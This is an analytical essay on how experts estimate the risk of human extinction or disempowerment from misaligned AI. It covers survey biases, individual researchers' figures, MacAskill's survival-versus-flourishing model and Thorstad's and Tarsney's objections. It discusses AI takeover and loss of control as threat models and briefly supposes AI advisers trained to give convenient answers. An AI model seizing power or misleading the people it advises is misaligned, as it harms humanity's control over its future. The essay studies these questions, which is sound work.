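Experts can disagree widely even when the question is clear. In a review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the institute in which a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81 per cent, while another quarter put it at 30. Since experts disagree this much about a question that a published proof would settle, it isn't surprising that they also disagree about whether humans will lose control.

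### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He particularly disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. That objection is fair for the question with five outcomes, but the three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and their results were similar or higher.

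Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey but later regretted it, because the survey never said how AI was supposed to cause extinction. Leaving out the mechanism lets researchers ask about the total risk rather than the risk from one scenario. But each respondent then has to imagine a scenario, and the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggests that they will imagine very different ones. Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, replied to such criticism that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that there should be at least one survey about it.

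Critics also suspected that the respondents were unrepresentative. Only 15 per cent of those invited took the 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation and thought that busy senior people would do the same. She also complained that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. They couldn't make the same comparison for researchers from the ethics conferences, because they hadn't invited anyone on the basis of work presented there.

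In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives further reasons to doubt that worried people inflated the result. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and 95 per cent of those who started finished. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the headline figure can't come entirely from people with a special interest in the risk.

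Grace's evidence makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could still move the median. In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave the worst of five outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. If only 45 per cent of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 47 per cent, and the median would fall below 5 per cent. Some of the biases Grace measured also shift the results in opposite directions. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

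Self-selection is much stronger when people choose to attend an event about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a question adapted from the first one in the 2023 survey. Self-selection probably isn't the only reason the mean was so high, because the audience chose from ranges and the question had an added condition about AI advances being "unimpeded". The table compares this audience with the other groups and with 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk.

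| Group | Year of survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience at Harvard | 2025 or 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Bensinger's respondents | 2021 | Future worth drastically less because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| People at the summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| AI safety and governance researchers | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
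| Published AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | |

The groups near the top are mostly people with a particular interest in AI risk, but the questions near the bottom are also narrower, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent is due to the people rather than the questions. In the 2023 survey, where everyone answered the same set of questions, those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it.

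The wording of a question can change the answers greatly, even within one group. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents in the survey, asked about every occupation instead, gave the same chance by 2116, although it is hard to see how an occupation could be more than a set of tasks. When Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the size of existential risks from AI, the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw example odds of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, because they know the subject and are used to numbers, but don't rule out a similar effect.

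People may also overlook the risk unless somebody mentions it. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. That is compatible with half of researchers giving it a 10 per cent chance when asked directly, because someone can take a risk seriously and still worry more about misinformation or jobs. Like Grace, I wouldn't read the direct answers as precise forecasts. She treats them as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

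### What individual researchers say

After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, several others gave public estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*), but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

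Some gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss in an interview with the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high.

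| Person | Date | Figure | What it measures | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century | None, but allows for humanity's response |
| Garfinkel | 2021 | 0.4% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | None |
| Soares | 2021 | Over 77% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | No percentage, but practically certain | Everyone dies | Somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques |
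| Hinton | September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | None |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction from AI within a decade | None |
| Nanda | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Irving | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date | None stated |
| Williams | September 2026 | 70% (reported) | Human extinction within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

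Four of these people said about 10 per cent or a little more, but they don't agree as closely as this suggests. Hinton and Hubinger gave estimates for a single decade, so their estimates for all time should be higher, perhaps much higher. Ord considered a century and included catastrophes that people survive. Williams's 70 per cent applies only if governments and companies don't act.

The people in such tables are also self-selected. Palisade Research admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Researchers who think the risk is negligible have less reason to announce a number. On the other hand, one respondent to the 2020 survey of safety researchers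 later wrote that they had felt uneasy giving high figures, because these might make the whole community look a bit weird.

In September 2026, Christiano also warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but gave no percentage (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). This sounds more urgent than his 2021 interview, but it concerns the chance of losing control soon. That chance could have risen because he expects powerful AI earlier, even if his estimate of the total loss has stayed the same.

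## Is misalignment the largest part of what the future stands to lose?

Christiano told Filan that misalignment accounts for only a minority of humanity's shortfall from its potential. That could mean 45 per cent or 2 per cent, and he didn't say what makes up the rest. MacAskill's *Better Futures* attempts a breakdown, in which all near-term catastrophes combined, including AI takeover, make up a small part of the shortfall.

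### Survival multiplied by flourishing

The model behind the series appears in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement from the research organisation where MacAskill works. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 100 per cent. The expected value of the future is then roughly the chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving later centuries, times the average value of a future that survives both. The supplement assumes that nobody today can affect the middle term. That term then multiplies every option by the same amount and drops out of any comparison, which leaves

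$$E[V] \approx S \times F$$

where $S$ is the chance of surviving this century and $F$ is flourishing, the average value of the futures that avoid catastrophe. The table uses MacAskill's illustrative numbers.

| | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Full flourishing | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
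| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92 points |

Ensuring full flourishing would add 36 times as much expected value as ensuring survival. But the 2 points from ensuring survival are a fifth of what humanity could expect if it were sure to survive, so someone who accepts every number in the table could also say that the risk to survival makes the expected future 20 per cent worse.

The separate gains add up to 74 points, not 92, because survival is worth more when the future is better. If people had already raised flourishing to 100 per cent, removing the same 20 per cent risk would add 20 points. The share of the shortfall due to catastrophe therefore depends on how one expects flourishing to change later. Whether catastrophe accounts for 2 points or 20, it is a minority of the 92-point shortfall.

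The ratio between the two gains is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

which equals 1 when $S$ and $F$ are the same. Whichever percentage is lower marks the bigger problem. Forethought considers values from 65 per cent survival with 50 per cent flourishing, where the ratio is 1.9, to 99 per cent survival with 1 per cent flourishing, where it is 9,801. Its own best guess is around 100. A pessimist who puts survival at 10 per cent and flourishing at 50 would gain 45 points from certain survival and only 5 from full flourishing. MacAskill accepts this. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the 2025 post that launched the series, he says the argument doesn't work for people who think doom very likely.

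### Misalignment can lower both factors

A failure to survive can have causes other than AI, such as a pandemic that kills everyone, so misalignment accounts for only part of the 2 points. If its share were the same as in Ord's estimates, where unaligned AI makes up about three fifths of the total risk, it would account for about 1.2 points.

Some of the damage from misalignment could also count as low flourishing. The supplement counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Suppose an aligned future would be worth 10 per cent of the best one, but a misaligned AI takes over and leaves a twentieth of that value. The resulting future is worth 0.5 per cent, so it counts as survival, and the 9.5 points lost count as a shortfall in flourishing. MacAskill's informal summaries treat AI takeover as a survival problem, which is fine if the AI creates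 practically nothing of value. But for anyone who expects a takeover to leave even a few per cent of the aligned future's value, the ratio of 36 doesn't compare misalignment with everything else.

The safest worlds may also be the best ones. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has flourishing at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the badly run world has flourishing at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The averages are still 10 and 20 per cent, but 95 per cent of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, which wouldn't have achieved much anyway. Removing the whole risk therefore adds only 0.38 percentage points instead of 2. Even as a share of the future humanity would otherwise expect, the loss from a 20 per cent risk is then less than 4 per cent.

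A commenter on the launch post thought the connection might run the other way, because competition between companies and countries has driven a lot of human progress but also makes AI more dangerous. A single authority might therefore improve the world's odds of survival but lead to a worse future. MacAskill replied that past success under competition might not carry over to a world with advanced AI. He added that if one extra effort prevented a catastrophe, everyone else had left that danger in place, which suggests the world was poorly run. Both effects seem plausible, and the numbers in Forethought's example are invented, so the correction could be much smaller than a factor of five.

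### Why a good future might be only a tenth as good as the best

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and argue that very few futures are, unless people deliberately aim for them. On their scale, a future is worth 10 per cent if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Partly because of this measure, they don't find it obvious that a peaceful and prosperous civilisation would miss 90 per cent of what it could have achieved, and most people wouldn't expect it to.

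They first argue from history that a society can become much richer and still make a moral mistake large enough to spoil most of what it has achieved. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't see that these arrangements were wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare.

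They then describe a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live very happy lives, free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. This society could still have a serious flaw that nobody living there would complain about. If a larger population of happy people is better, a society that stays near the Sun wastes almost everything. If people own conscious software and use it however they like, they may be mistreating most of the minds in existence. If learning and friendship matter in themselves, a society where everyone is blissful but nobody learns anything or has friends would be a disaster. But if only pleasure matters, a society full of scholars and friendships might waste enormous resources that could have produced more bliss.

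There may be no safe choice about the rights of digital minds that every reasonable moral view would approve of. If digital minds get no rights, people may exploit them on a vast scale. If they get full rights, including votes, they could soon outnumber humans and control society, and anyone who thinks human values are special might consider nearly all of the future's value lost.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many such factors. In their toy model, each factor gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the best future in a thousand is worth about 0.48. The average future is worth about 0.03, which is 6 or 7 per cent of that, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half as much as the best in a thousand.

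The model makes good futures rare partly because it treats the factors as independent. If all five always had the same score, perhaps because the same wise or foolish people decided everything, the average future would have 17 per cent of the value of a near-best one, and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. MacAskill raises an uncomfortable political implication in the comments on the launch post. If value multiplies across factors, it's better for them to succeed or fail together, which is more likely under a single decision-maker. A real chance of a near-best outcome could then be worth more than a guaranteed decent one. He says he is torn about this but still favours decentralised power as a starting point.

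### Would people look for the best futures?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the rarity of great futures among possible futures does not by itself make them unlikely, because people may aim for them. Hardly any arrangements of metal can fly, but there are plenty of aeroplanes because engineers looked for the arrangements that work. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will search hard enough for a great future.

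People in a flawed utopia may not know that anything is missing, whereas an engineer can see when a plane doesn't fly. They might even design their children to be satisfied with the world as it is. To correct a mistake about digital minds, for example, they would have to recognise it, care enough to give up cheap labour, and then get the change through a political system in which others might disagree. Their AI advisers might not help much if developers had trained them to give convenient answers.

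Perhaps not everybody needs to care, if an altruistic minority could buy most of the distant galaxies from people who mainly want comfortable lives. But that depends on who owns the galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the first settlers may capture nearly all the resources anyone will ever reach. Those settlers might not be willing to trade. Giving everyone alive an equal share would prevent the first settlers from taking everything, but some people would waste their shares or use them to do harm.

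### What remains after alignment succeeds

Intent alignment doesn't improve what people want. A perfectly intent-aligned system could help its owner exploit digital minds or claim a galaxy as readily as it could help others stop them. Soares's near-certain utopia assumes a stronger kind of alignment.

Developers also have commercial reasons to stop at this weaker kind of alignment. They can pay people to compare poems or computer programs and train a system on the answers, but nobody can collect examples of the best possible civilisation. Customers also mostly pay to have tasks done. A system trained like this might be honest and useful without helping to move society towards an ideal that few of its users have thought about.

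As Kulveit and colleagues argue, society could also drift away from human interests even if every AI system does its job. People could ask their AI systems to help fix this, but only if enough people want it fixed and can agree on how.

Christiano also worries that humanity might settle on the wrong values. He told Filan that if the world with AI and the world without it ended up with different views of what is good, he wouldn't know which to trust, and the difference alone would scare him. He compares this to alignment because humanity doesn't get many tries, and nobody outside society could notice a mistake and start again. He gave no estimate of how much of the shortfall this risk accounts for.

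### How much the answer depends on ethics

The case for a very low flourishing figure is strongest if value grows in proportion to resources, so that two galaxies full of good lives are worth twice as much as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve a twenty-billionth of what is possible. Even a society that settled all of them would fall far short of what is possible if it put each planet's resources to an ordinary good use and the best use were thousands of times better.

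Many people would rather give up the moral theory than accept this. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, MacAskill considered a utopia that lasts five billion years but never leaves the solar system. About $10^{22}$ stars are within reach. Under classical utilitarianism, a 1 in $10^{22}$ chance of an ideal society around all of them, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of that utopia. He said this "seems wild" and called it the most troubling problem with classical utilitarianism.

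Another option is to cap how much value there can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most such caps don't help. If the cap applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the cap applies only to humanity's contribution, and we score good and bad things separately and then add the scores, the solar-system utopia can count as mostly great. But a civilisation around all $10^{22}$ stars would then fall below half the possible value if the equivalent of a single star system were put to bad use.

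Only one kind of theory they consider makes great futures easy to reach. It sets an upper limit on the value of humanity's contribution and subtracts the bad from the good before applying that limit. They object that this makes too much depend on tiny differences. Under such a theory, a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be as bad as extinction, but adding one more utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

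That result is strange, but not obviously stranger than preferring a 1 in $10^{22}$ chance of a huge utopia to the certainty of a small one. MacAskill said in the symposium that every available view has serious problems and that he isn't excited about any of them. So I think the argument gives good reason to doubt that great futures are easy to reach, but much weaker reason to believe in a flourishing figure as low as 10 per cent, let alone 1 per cent.

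Depending on the theory of value, fixing survival can gain nearly as much as fixing flourishing. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and gets the common-sense utopia if it survives. If that utopia is worth 80 per cent of the best future, fixing either problem gains 16 percentage points. But suppose someone divides their confidence equally among three theories, with the utopia worth 80 per cent under two of them and almost nothing under the third. The simple average is then 53 per cent, and fixing flourishing gains 3.5 times as much as fixing survival.

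Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this average but don't endorse it, because it assumes that extinction is an equally large loss on all three theories. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, the theory without a limit would have lost nearly all its influence on decisions about outcomes of a fixed size after that discovery, which seems the wrong way to respond to a bigger universe. Methods that avoid this give that theory more weight and make flourishing look worse. We therefore can't settle the ratio without first deciding how to compare moral theories that disagree about how much is at stake.

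### Leaving the problem to aligned AI

If misalignment is the last problem people have to solve themselves, it could matter most even if it directly causes little of the shortfall. Aligned AI could help later generations study ethics, settle their disagreements and design better institutions. Using the earlier table, someone who expected aligned AI to raise flourishing all the way to 100 per cent would count the 20 per cent risk of misalignment as a loss of 20 points, and would see little need to work on flourishing today.

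Forethought agrees that help from future AI can greatly reduce the value of starting now, but argues that even a 90 per cent reduction might leave a lot to gain, because some decisions will come early. For example, rules about asteroid mining could set precedents for dividing up other star systems, and developers are already choosing what values to give their AI systems. Some early work could serve both goals, since an AI with good values might still create a decent future if people lost control of it.

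It is hard to know how much any of this work would achieve, which MacAskill calls the strongest argument against his view. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so a given effort solves a smaller share of the problem. If these roughly cancel out, as Forethought assumes, and the problem is about 100 times larger, work on flourishing would be about 100 times more valuable. Yet the supplement concludes only that the two have comparable priority, probably because it treats the tractability guess as the least certain of the three estimates.

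The supplement's most persuasive reason for optimism is its comparison with AI safety. That field once looked hopeless, and MacAskill himself was sceptical, but people can now work at or donate to dozens of organisations. This shows that a neglected field can learn to use people and money, but it's weaker evidence that the work reduces the risk. The supplement also acknowledges that a new field takes years to build, so work on flourishing looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

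The argument about neglectedness starts with how much people care about staying alive. The US government values preventing one expected death at about $10 million, so Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance that everyone in the country dies. Few people would pay anything to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. In the symposium, Tremlett doubted that we could learn anything about extinction from a figure designed for comparing ordinary safety measures. That is a fair criticism of the trillion-dollar estimate, but people still seem to care more about their own survival than about subtle moral mistakes in the distant future.

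### The 2025 forum debate

The symposium was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which ran from 17 to 23 March 2025, five months before *Better Futures* came out. Forum users marked on a scale how much they agreed that extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive.

The definition of extinction caused confusion from the start. *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025) used "our" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so if conscious AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives, that would count as survival. Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter who guessed that only about a third of AI takeovers would kill practically all humans, couldn't tell whether a takeover that spared people counted as extinction or survival. He thought preventing takeover was a good use of extra effort, but whether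 this meant he agreed with the statement depended on the definition.

The symposium participants' estimates differed accordingly. Moorhouse put the chance of all Earth-originating intelligence going extinct this century at well under 1 per cent, because he could hardly imagine an AI disaster that left no AI behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that without a global moratorium, misaligned AI had about a 90 per cent chance of wiping out the biosphere, and he didn't think the surviving AI would matter morally. MacAskill gave a 1 to 5 per cent chance that intelligent life on Earth would pass a point of no return, after which no capable species would ever evolve again.

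Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that extinction lasts forever, while an improvement in values or institutions may fade over the centuries unless something locks it in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, either because advanced AI would enforce institutions indefinitely or because whoever settled a star system first could defend it against everyone else. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. If lock-in is unlikely, it's hard to see how anyone today could do much to increase flourishing in the long run.

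Many voters in the *Discussion Thread* had practical reasons for preferring to prevent extinction. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much harder. Another was reluctant to shape the future at all, because visions that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. On the other side, a voter who had come to think alignment was easy worried more that governments or companies would use obedient AI to lock humanity into a dystopia. Others expected so much suffering in the future that they weren't sure survival was good. The survival-times-flourishing model can represent that view with a negative figure for flourishing, in which case a higher chance of survival makes the expected future worse.

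Dan Keys, a commenter on Tremlett's announcement, doubted that the two kinds of work were separate. A serious car crash is bad because it might kill you and because your life might be much worse if you survive, and careful driving protects you from both. He thought preventing an AI takeover could likewise be the most valuable work on either side of the debate.

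## Does the claim survive doubts about the long-run future?

Losing a fifth of humanity's expected future would be an enormous loss on Bostrom's estimate of $10^{16}$ future lives on Earth alone, and a much smaller one if humanity could expect only a few more centuries. The percentage is the same in both cases because the size of the future cancels out. Someone can therefore accept a high estimate of the risk from misaligned AI and still doubt that much is at stake in the long run.

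### A fifth of a short future

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses this point against people who think the risk is high. He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, $v$. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, $r$, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives one century with probability $1-r$, two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

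$$V = v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+\dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, that comes to $4v$, or four centuries' worth of value. With a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is $999v$.

Suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but can't change the risk in any later century. Humanity is then certain to get $v$ from this century, and people at the end of it have the same prospects as we do now, which are worth $4v$. The total is $5v$, so this century's risk reduces what humanity could otherwise expect by a fifth, which is the value of one century.

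This century's risk loses us one century of expected value, whatever the size of the risk. Without it the future would be worth $v/r$, so losing a share $r$ of that future loses $r \times v/r = v$. A higher risk takes a larger share of a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. If effort reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, that reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off the risk is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20 per cent, and half a century if it is 2 per cent.

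A century of human life is still a lot to save. If halving this century's risk is worth half a century, a person who contributes a thousandth of the halving, as in Christiano's 1 in 20,000, secures about 18 days of life for everyone on Earth. That is a lot for one career to achieve. Thorstad's example is an action that reduces the risk by a trillionth. With 8 billion people, a trillionth of a century is less than one year of one person's life, and helping several people out of poverty may well be worth more. His argument therefore matters most when the chance of making a difference is so tiny that only a vast future could make the action worthwhile.

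Assuming that later centuries are better doesn't rescue the pessimist's case. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20 per cent, but nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2 per cent. Thorstad also considers permanent cuts, which reduce the risk in every future century. In the original model with a 20 per cent risk, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth only five ninths of a century, and even one of 90 per cent is worth 45 centuries.

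### Will the danger pass?

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay at 20 per cent. On what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will fall to a low level if humanity survives it. Ord and Carl Shulman hold this view, according to the newsletter Future Matters.

Thorstad extends the model to cover this. If the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, removing all of this century's risk is worth

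$$v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + r(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}$$

where $V_{\text{safe}}$ is the value of a future at the lower risk. The table applies his formula with a risk of 20 per cent during the dangerous period. The entries are in centuries' worth of value.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
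| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 centuries | 9 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 centuries | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This century's risk reduces the expected future by 20 per cent in every cell, because everything later depends on getting through the century. Two people who agree on that percentage could still disagree by a factor of 2,000 about the size of the expected loss.

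Even the largest entry is far below what Bostrom had in mind. At a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, humanity would last about a million years on average. For an average of a billion years, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century. A follow-up paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), lists ignoring this background risk as one of the common errors in such calculations.

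Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Pessimists think the present is dangerous because people have invented powerful technologies, and future technologies will be even more powerful. So pessimists need a reason to expect the risk to fall, and he finds the proposed reasons too weak.

One reason to expect the risk to fall is that humanity will grow wiser, which Ord describes as acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad tries to estimate how much unity could help. Two countries each have more than 15 per cent of the world's population. Even for a country with 5 per cent, uniting the world would multiply the number of people its leaders must protect by no more than 20. That might make safety 20 times as important to whoever is in charge, but the pessimist needs the risk to fall by a much larger factor.

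Thorstad takes an economic argument by Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas pessimists worry most about AI and engineered diseases, where the risk comes from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system built to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send them towards it. And the model describes what societies ought to spend, while real countries have a strong incentive to let others pay.

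Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a misaligned superintelligence that controls the whole Earth but can't deal with a few colonists on Mars.

These are good objections, but in a footnote he sets aside the most relevant reply, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Aligned AI systems might detect engineered diseases early or enforce agreements between countries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think institutions run by AI could stay stable for millions of years, and if they are right, the dangerous period might last one century or less. That stability would also preserve any mistakes the institutions made. If people instead have to control powerful AI through oversight, and oversight has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each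 year, the risk is nearly 10 per cent per century and the future is worth only about ten centuries.

The optimistic version may matter even to someone who finds it unlikely. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger ends this century, leaving a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, and a 90 per cent chance that it never ends. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 201 centuries on average. The average falls below ten centuries only if the chance of the optimistic version is less than about 1 in 220. I don't think Thorstad's objections justify putting it that low, though nearly all of the 201 centuries come from a scenario that probably won't happen.

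### Can anyone foresee effects so far ahead?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether anything people do now could predictably improve the far future, which he defines as starting a thousand years from now. Experts on politics and economics often forecast poorly, sometimes hardly better than chance, and their accuracy falls as they forecast further ahead. Human societies may also be chaotic, so that a tiny difference today leads to a completely different world later. Tarsney finds it hard to think of people who successfully predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead.

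He concentrates on attempts to put the world into a better state that lasts. Such an attempt must meet four conditions: the state is better than the alternative, people can make it more likely, it lasts, and the alternative would also have lasted. If another intelligent species would soon replace humanity and do just as well, for example, the fourth condition would fail, and saving humanity would make little lasting difference.

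Preventing an AI takeover meets the last two conditions better than most things people could do for the far future. AI systems that held power could keep it for a very long time and stop anyone else from taking their place. It is much less clear that people can tell which actions today make a takeover less likely.

Tarsney uses a single constant annual probability to represent all the later events that could wipe out a difference made today. These include a catastrophe destroying a civilisation that people had saved, and a new civilisation arising where one had died out. He then compares two ways to spend \$1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives.

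He deliberately makes the second option unattractive. In the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, he estimates that \$1 million buys 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work people will do in the next thousand years. He assumes this raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion.

If civilisation eventually spreads to other stars, the research still does more good as long as the annual probability of a wiping-out event is below about 0.0135 per cent, according to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper. If civilisation stays on Earth and stops growing, the probability has to be below about 0.0000012 per cent. We can roughly check the second threshold. With an annual probability $q$, a difference lasts $1/q$ years on average. If a year of civilisation is worth about 6 billion years of healthy life, the two options are equal when

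$$\frac{2\times10^{-14}\times 6\times10^{9}}{q} = 10{,}000$$

which gives $q = 1.2\times10^{-8}$. The difference would have to last more than 80 million years on average, which is a lot to ask of a civilisation confined to one planet.

Less cautious assumptions change the result completely. If the research raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and a future civilisation on Earth were worth 100 times as much as today's, any annual probability below 0.6 per cent would be low enough. Christiano's guess about early alignment research was far more optimistic, implying that \$1 million spent on ten people for a year would save about 1 in 40,000 of the expected future. If we treat this as a chance of saving civilisation, it is worth 150,000 years of healthy life in the first year alone, without any predictions about the far future.

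Tarsney concludes that someone who simply maximizes expected value should still favour the far future, because even small chances of an enormous civilisation outweigh everything else, but that the case may then rest on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. Many people think expected value is a bad guide in such cases. According to Future Matters, Gregory Lewis has pointed out that society already takes one-in-a-million chances seriously in aviation safety and asteroid defence. His point gives considerable support for acting on a risk like 10 per cent, of which one person might remove a noticeable part, but hardly any for acting on a chance of 2 in 100 trillion.

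Tarsney's challenge concerns how much good people can do by trying to prevent the loss from misaligned AI, not how large that loss would be. A forecaster could accept the whole challenge without lowering an estimate of 10 or 20 per cent.

### If people who may never exist don't count

A more basic objection comes from person-affecting views, on which it is no loss if people never come to exist. If these views are right, the share of the long-run future at risk could be large and correctly estimated but hardly matter morally.

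These views are attractive, but few people accept what they imply about bad lives. If creating a happy person isn't good, since that person would otherwise never have existed, then by the same reasoning, creating someone who will be tortured isn't bad. Defenders can say that bad new lives count and good ones don't, but then future people can only make the world worse, and an empty universe looks better than almost any inhabited one.

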